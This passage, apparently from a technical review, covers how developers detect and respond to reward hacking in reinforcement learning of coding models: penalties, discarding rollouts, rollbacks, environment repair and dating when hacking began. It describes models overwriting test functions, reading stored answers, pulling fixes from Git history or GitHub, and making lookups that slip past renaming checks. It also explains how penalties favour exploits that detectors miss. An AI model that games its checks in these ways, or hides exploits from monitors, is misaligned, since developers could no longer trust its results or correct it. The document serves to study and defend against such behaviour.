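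By the same logic, the decision to switch to a penalty should depend on the share of flags that are correct as well as the number of flags. Early in training, nearly all of the 25 or so rollouts that the basic coding probe flags per update are innocent. If half of the 256 rollouts later become exploits and the probe's error rates stay the same, it flags about 65 exploits and 12 innocent rollouts. A penalty then makes much more sense, because 84% of the flags are correct.

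A high flag rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hacking often. In the run described earlier, where a probe flagged about 60% of rollouts, every flag was a false positive, so switching to a penalty would have punished only rollouts without hacks. The developer can detect this problem by running an outcome check on a sample of flagged rollouts before switching.

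## When should training be stopped, repaired and rolled back?

Penalizing and discarding change what a flagged rollout contributes to an update. Rolling back removes the updates themselves.

### From a rising flag rate to a restored checkpoint

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer logs the share of flagged rollouts at every update and halts the run when it begins to rise.
2. They work out when the rise began, often called the onset of hacking.
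3. They look up which environments the flagged rollouts came from, and where the model suddenly succeeds after a long time without progress. Reading those rollouts shows how the exploit works.
4. They close the loophole in every environment that has it and write a check that recognizes the exploit if it comes back.
5. They restore a checkpoint from before the onset and resume training.

If the flag rate rises again, they repeat the procedure.

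The main argument for this approach is that the developer uses the detector's output to decide what to do, but never includes it in the reward. Under a penalty, an exploit that the detector misses earns more than one it catches, so training pushes the model towards evasion. Here, both earn the same, so the model may still learn an exploit that the detector misses, but only by chance. A probe that would deteriorate under a penalty can therefore stay accurate for longer.

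But rolling back protects against undetected exploits no better than a penalty does, because those exploits still earn their full reward.

Repeated restarts also favour hidden exploits slightly. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of hacking visibly, 10% of hacking invisibly and 60% of not hacking. A developer who restarts whenever hacking is visible ends up with an invisibly hacking model 10 / (10 + 60) = 14% of the time, compared with 10% without restarts. The pressure towards hidden exploits is still much weaker than under a penalty, which involves comparing thousands of rollouts.

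Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, point out another indirect incentive. If a judge that reads the model's reasoning decides which environments need repair, the developer will first repair those where the model openly describes its cheating, while exploits for which the model gives an innocent explanation keep earning reward. Lu and colleagues therefore base repairs only on what happens when the code runs.

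### How large a rise is worth acting on?

False positives can hide the start of a rise in reward hacking. Over ten updates of the run_tests() experiments, the judge described earlier would wrongly flag about 90 of 2,560 rollouts, and that number would often vary by about 10 by chance. If 2% of rollouts became exploits, the judge would raise about 30 more flags, a noticeable increase. The basic probe would wrongly flag about 250 rollouts and raise only about 20 more flags for the same exploits, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

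Waiting for a clearer signal is risky because hacking can spread quickly. In a run without intervention, Lu and colleagues saw little hacking for 50 updates, but by update 72 the ten-update average had passed 20% of rollouts. A rising flag rate can be a false alarm, but checking a sample of flagged rollouts takes much less time than repeating part of the run.

EleutherAI is working on a way to warn of hacking earlier, by estimating its rate while it is still too low to measure by ordinary sampling. The method uses importance sampling, which generates exploits from a source that produces them more often and weights each by how likely the model would be to write it. If the expected number of hacks across all the run's rollouts is far below one, the run is unlikely to produce a model that hacks. But exploits can take very many forms, so the estimate may miss most of them.

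The run_tests() environment would fail such a test from the start. The first coding study generated 51,200 rollouts per run. At the model's initial rate of 0.09%, about 46 of them would be exploits or attempted exploits even if training never reinforced the behaviour.

### What going back costs

Suppose a developer in that study notices the hacking at update 100 and goes back to update 60. Repeating those 40 updates adds a fifth to the compute for the 200-update run. According to *Steering RL Training*, a run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, so the repeated part would take about 36 minutes. It would replace 10,240 rollouts. For comparison, discarding with the basic probe would remove about 5,000 rollouts that contained no hack over 200 updates if the probe's false-positive rate stayed at 9.6%.

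Rolling back without a repair only delays the hacking. If 0.09% of rollouts contain an exploit or an attempt at one, and each update uses 256 rollouts, the model would produce about nine in the 40 repeated updates. Some of these would fail, but under GRPO a single success in a group of failed rollouts gets a very large advantage. All the untreated runs discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 updates, so the restored model would probably be hacking again by about update 100, and the 40 repeated updates would have been wasted.

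The repair is easy in this environment because all 992 problems share one loophole. In more varied environments, a program can do much of the repair. Lu and colleagues repaired 256 small software projects with 11 original patches, which their system copied to similar projects 341 times. This took about half a GPU-hour, compared with 108 to 196 GPU-hours for a training run.

Rolling back a large run discards much more work. At about 25,000 rollouts per update, going back ten updates in the training of *MiMo-V2.6* would lose about 250,000 rollouts. Restarting a run is not unusual, however. The MiMo-V2.6 team restarted one run after a crash in the cluster that ran its cybersecurity tasks and another after the network connection to the grader failed.

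The developer also loses any honest skills the model learned after the checkpoint. Restoring only part of the model could avoid this if the fault lay in that part. The MiMo-V2.6 team did this to diagnose a technical problem with the router, the component that distributes work among the model's specialized subnetworks. Restoring the router's original weights solved the problem without lowering benchmark scores. A hacking habit is unlikely to be confined to one component unless the developer has used a method like GRAFT to put it there.

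### Repairing the environment without going back

Lu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a developer needs to restore the old checkpoint. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking solutions, then ran 160 updates of GRPO on projects with eight kinds of loophole. Their detector checked what each passing solution did when it ran, such as whether it changed the tests or read stored answers.

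Flagged rollouts kept their reward, but each flag prompted a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to propose a repair. The repair took effect only if it met three conditions:

- It left the task description and the existing test requirements intact.
- The exploit now failed.
- A known correct solution still passed.

The last two conditions also protect against false positives. If the detector flags an honest solution by mistake, a patch that makes that solution fail will normally make the known correct solution fail too. In two runs, honest solutions triggered 448 repair attempts, and the system rejected all of them.

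The table compares the responses. The held-out tasks still had their loopholes, and the last column counts only correct solutions.

| Response | Hacking during training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved in at least one of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Zero flagged rollouts | 0.1% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Discard flagged rollouts | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
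| Remove flagged environments | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repair from the start of training | 0.1% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Repair after hacking has taken over | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

Zeroing, discarding and early repair all prevented hacking. Discarding may have avoided the leak seen with run_tests() because this detector also flagged correct solutions that tampered with the tests. The model solved the most tasks with repairs, and Lu and colleagues found that the differences from zeroing and discarding were statistically significant. But they trained each model with only one seed, so another set of runs could rank the methods differently.

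The paper attributes the weaker result from zeroing rewards to false positives. Valid but slow solutions exceeded the detector's time limit and lost their reward, at a rate of more than ten for every real exploit.

Removing flagged environments failed badly. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions and a single flag removes an environment, one with 16 honest solutions has a 56% chance of removal each time it comes up. By update 55, only 5 of the 256 environments remained, and by the end of training the model was hacking in most of its rollouts on them.

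The last row of the table is the best evidence for rolling back. Lu and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 88% of its training rollouts and repaired its environments while training continued. Measured hacking fell to zero within two updates, but after 80 updates the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on the held-out tasks. The rapid fall was probably misleading, because they count a rollout as a hack only if it passes the tests. After a repair, an attempted exploit fails and isn't counted, even if the model tries it as often as before.

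In two other runs, each repair was delayed by 20 or 50 updates. The model therefore began training with every loophole open, but the repairs took effect before hacking became common. Hacking on the held-out tasks stayed at 0.3% or less. Restoring a checkpoint from before an outbreak and repairing the environment would put a model in much the same position, so these runs suggest that a rollback would work.

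This evidence is indirect. None of the runs restored an earlier checkpoint, and no controlled experiment seems to have compared rolling back with penalizing or discarding.

### When a repair needs new tests

Protecting files doesn't help if the tests are too weak. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the two public examples used the inputs 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model changed no files and read no stored answers. It returned 1 for every input that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15.

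To find incorrect solutions that pass the tests, Lu and colleagues generate five new inputs from the task description and run every passing solution in a group on them. If two solutions disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the repair model writes new tests for the disputed cases. On 32 tasks with weak tests, this reduced hacking over 60 updates from 22.3% to 2.1%. When all the solutions make the same mistake, they agree, so a separate check has to compare their output with the task description.

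### Dating the onset of hacking

To choose a checkpoint, the developer has to know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI agent can work this out from training logs. In the paper's test environment, CHERRL, a judge model scores tasks such as following detailed instructions and answering health questions. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a planted shortcut, such as self-praise or certain words.

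The researchers planted the shortcut, so they can track the reward with and without the bonus. They place the onset at the first update where the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result as the reference onset, with the earliest and latest results as the range.

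The agent sees only the prompts, answers, visible scores and scoring criteria. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it occurs and narrows down when it became common. The table shows the agent's results, measured in training updates, with the better of two underlying models.

| Task and shortcut | Reference onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
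| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Instructions, particular format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Health, phrases of blessing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |

The errors add up to 120 updates, of which 82 come from the run with the format shortcut, where hacking grew so slowly that its onset was hard to define. Simpler methods did worse. General coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 updates, and two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

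A late estimate is worse than an early one, because rolling back too little restores a model that has already begun to hack, while rolling back too far only wastes training. The agent's estimate was later than the reference date in four of the six runs. Rolling back to 20 updates before each estimate would have restored a checkpoint from before the reference date in five of the six.

Each of the six runs contained hacking through one planted shortcut, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how it would cope with several exploits at once. Dating an exploit is often easier in coding, if the developer has stored the rollouts. Once they know that the exploit overwrites run_tests(), they can search for that function in every earlier rollout. They should count failed and unnecessary attempts too, because these can become common before successful exploits do.

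### Checkpoints that only look clean

A checkpoint can have a tendency to hack that does not show in its behavior. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model had imitated thousands of hacking solutions before reinforcement learning, yet it hacked in none of 960 attempts on the held-out tasks. When nobody intervened, hacking still became dominant by update 72. Khalifa and colleagues found that even a few cheats among the supervised examples can have a similar effect.

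If the tendency to hack came from supervised training, every checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run already has it. The developer would have to clean the supervised data and repeat that stage as well, or rely on repairs to keep the tendency from earning reward. A checkpoint can also look clean because it was saved during a temporary lull. Small models, for example, stopped rewriting the tests for about 15 updates and then started again.

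After seeing reward hacks in early experiments, the MiMo-V2.6 team tried to reduce the model's tendency to hack by creating training examples in which the model recognizes its faulty reasoning, corrects it and continues with the intended task. The team says these examples improved the model's behaviour, but it also repaired the environments, so the examples' separate effect on the final run is unclear.

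### What developers do in real runs

Developers mostly report repairs, and many of these repairs stop models from looking up the answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, describe a typical case. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs in software projects and found that it obtained the original code in four ways:

- It searched the project's Git history, the record of past changes.
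- It downloaded the source from GitHub with command-line tools.
- It downloaded the published package with the installer pip.
- It wrote Python code to fetch the source.

He and colleagues disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked network access except to approved services. The trained model solved 56.4% of problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, up from 41.8% before training. They do not report a run without the safeguards, so we don't know how much the repair contributed, and they do not mention a restart.

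*Maco-RL* reports that models copied fixes in benchmark tests as well as in training. The same leak can therefore inflate the scores a developer uses to judge whether a repaired model has improved.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs during training in unusual detail. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and audited its rollouts every one to three days. Over the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, although some of these were for broken tasks or crashes. In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the reference answer, usually in feedback or error messages.

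The team checked for many rollouts with exactly the same score. In a task to build an interpreter for the WebAssembly format, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74, the score for a program that printed "error" for every input and 75% of the best honest score. The team also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they really did.

Blocking one hack often led to another. After the team removed the Git history from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the fix from GitHub instead. These sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

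In another environment, the model had to write a compiler, but one submission looked up stored outputs for the test programs. The environment already checked for this by renaming variables and changing the spacing, so the submission ignored names and spacing when it looked up a program. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. More thorough changes to the programs made its lookups fail 98.6% of the time, but only new programs for every test would close the loophole completely. Zarov and colleagues conclude that a repair should enforce the property the task requires instead of blocking one known exploit.

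Some of their repairs also blocked honest submissions. A developer therefore has to test a repair on known good solutions before using compute on a restored run. Lu and colleagues automate this test.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) suggests that most developers have a lot to repair. In its audit, three leading models searched for exploits in 1,860 benchmark tasks and found them in 409. Many tasks had several exploits, so the paper recommends searching again after every repair.

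Before training, the MiMo-V2.6 team used a dedicated agent to search for exploits. The agent found many that the team had not seen in earlier runs. The team repaired the environments and reran the agent until it found no more, but still needed regular audits during training. Lu and colleagues' results also show that a search before training may not be enough. When their system worked on each project separately and only before the first update, it fixed 9 of 256 projects, and hacking still took over.

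The *IQuest-Q1* developers turn discovered exploits into rules that block similar commands before they run. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding rewards during training when unwanted behaviour appears. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also warned that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

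He and colleagues, Zarov and colleagues and the MiMo-V2.6 team explain their repairs in some detail, but none of them describes going back to an earlier checkpoint because of hacking. Continuing from the current weights takes less compute than rolling back, and it may be enough if the repair comes early. To check whether the model still tends to hack after a repair, a developer could test it on a few environments with open loopholes that were kept out of training.
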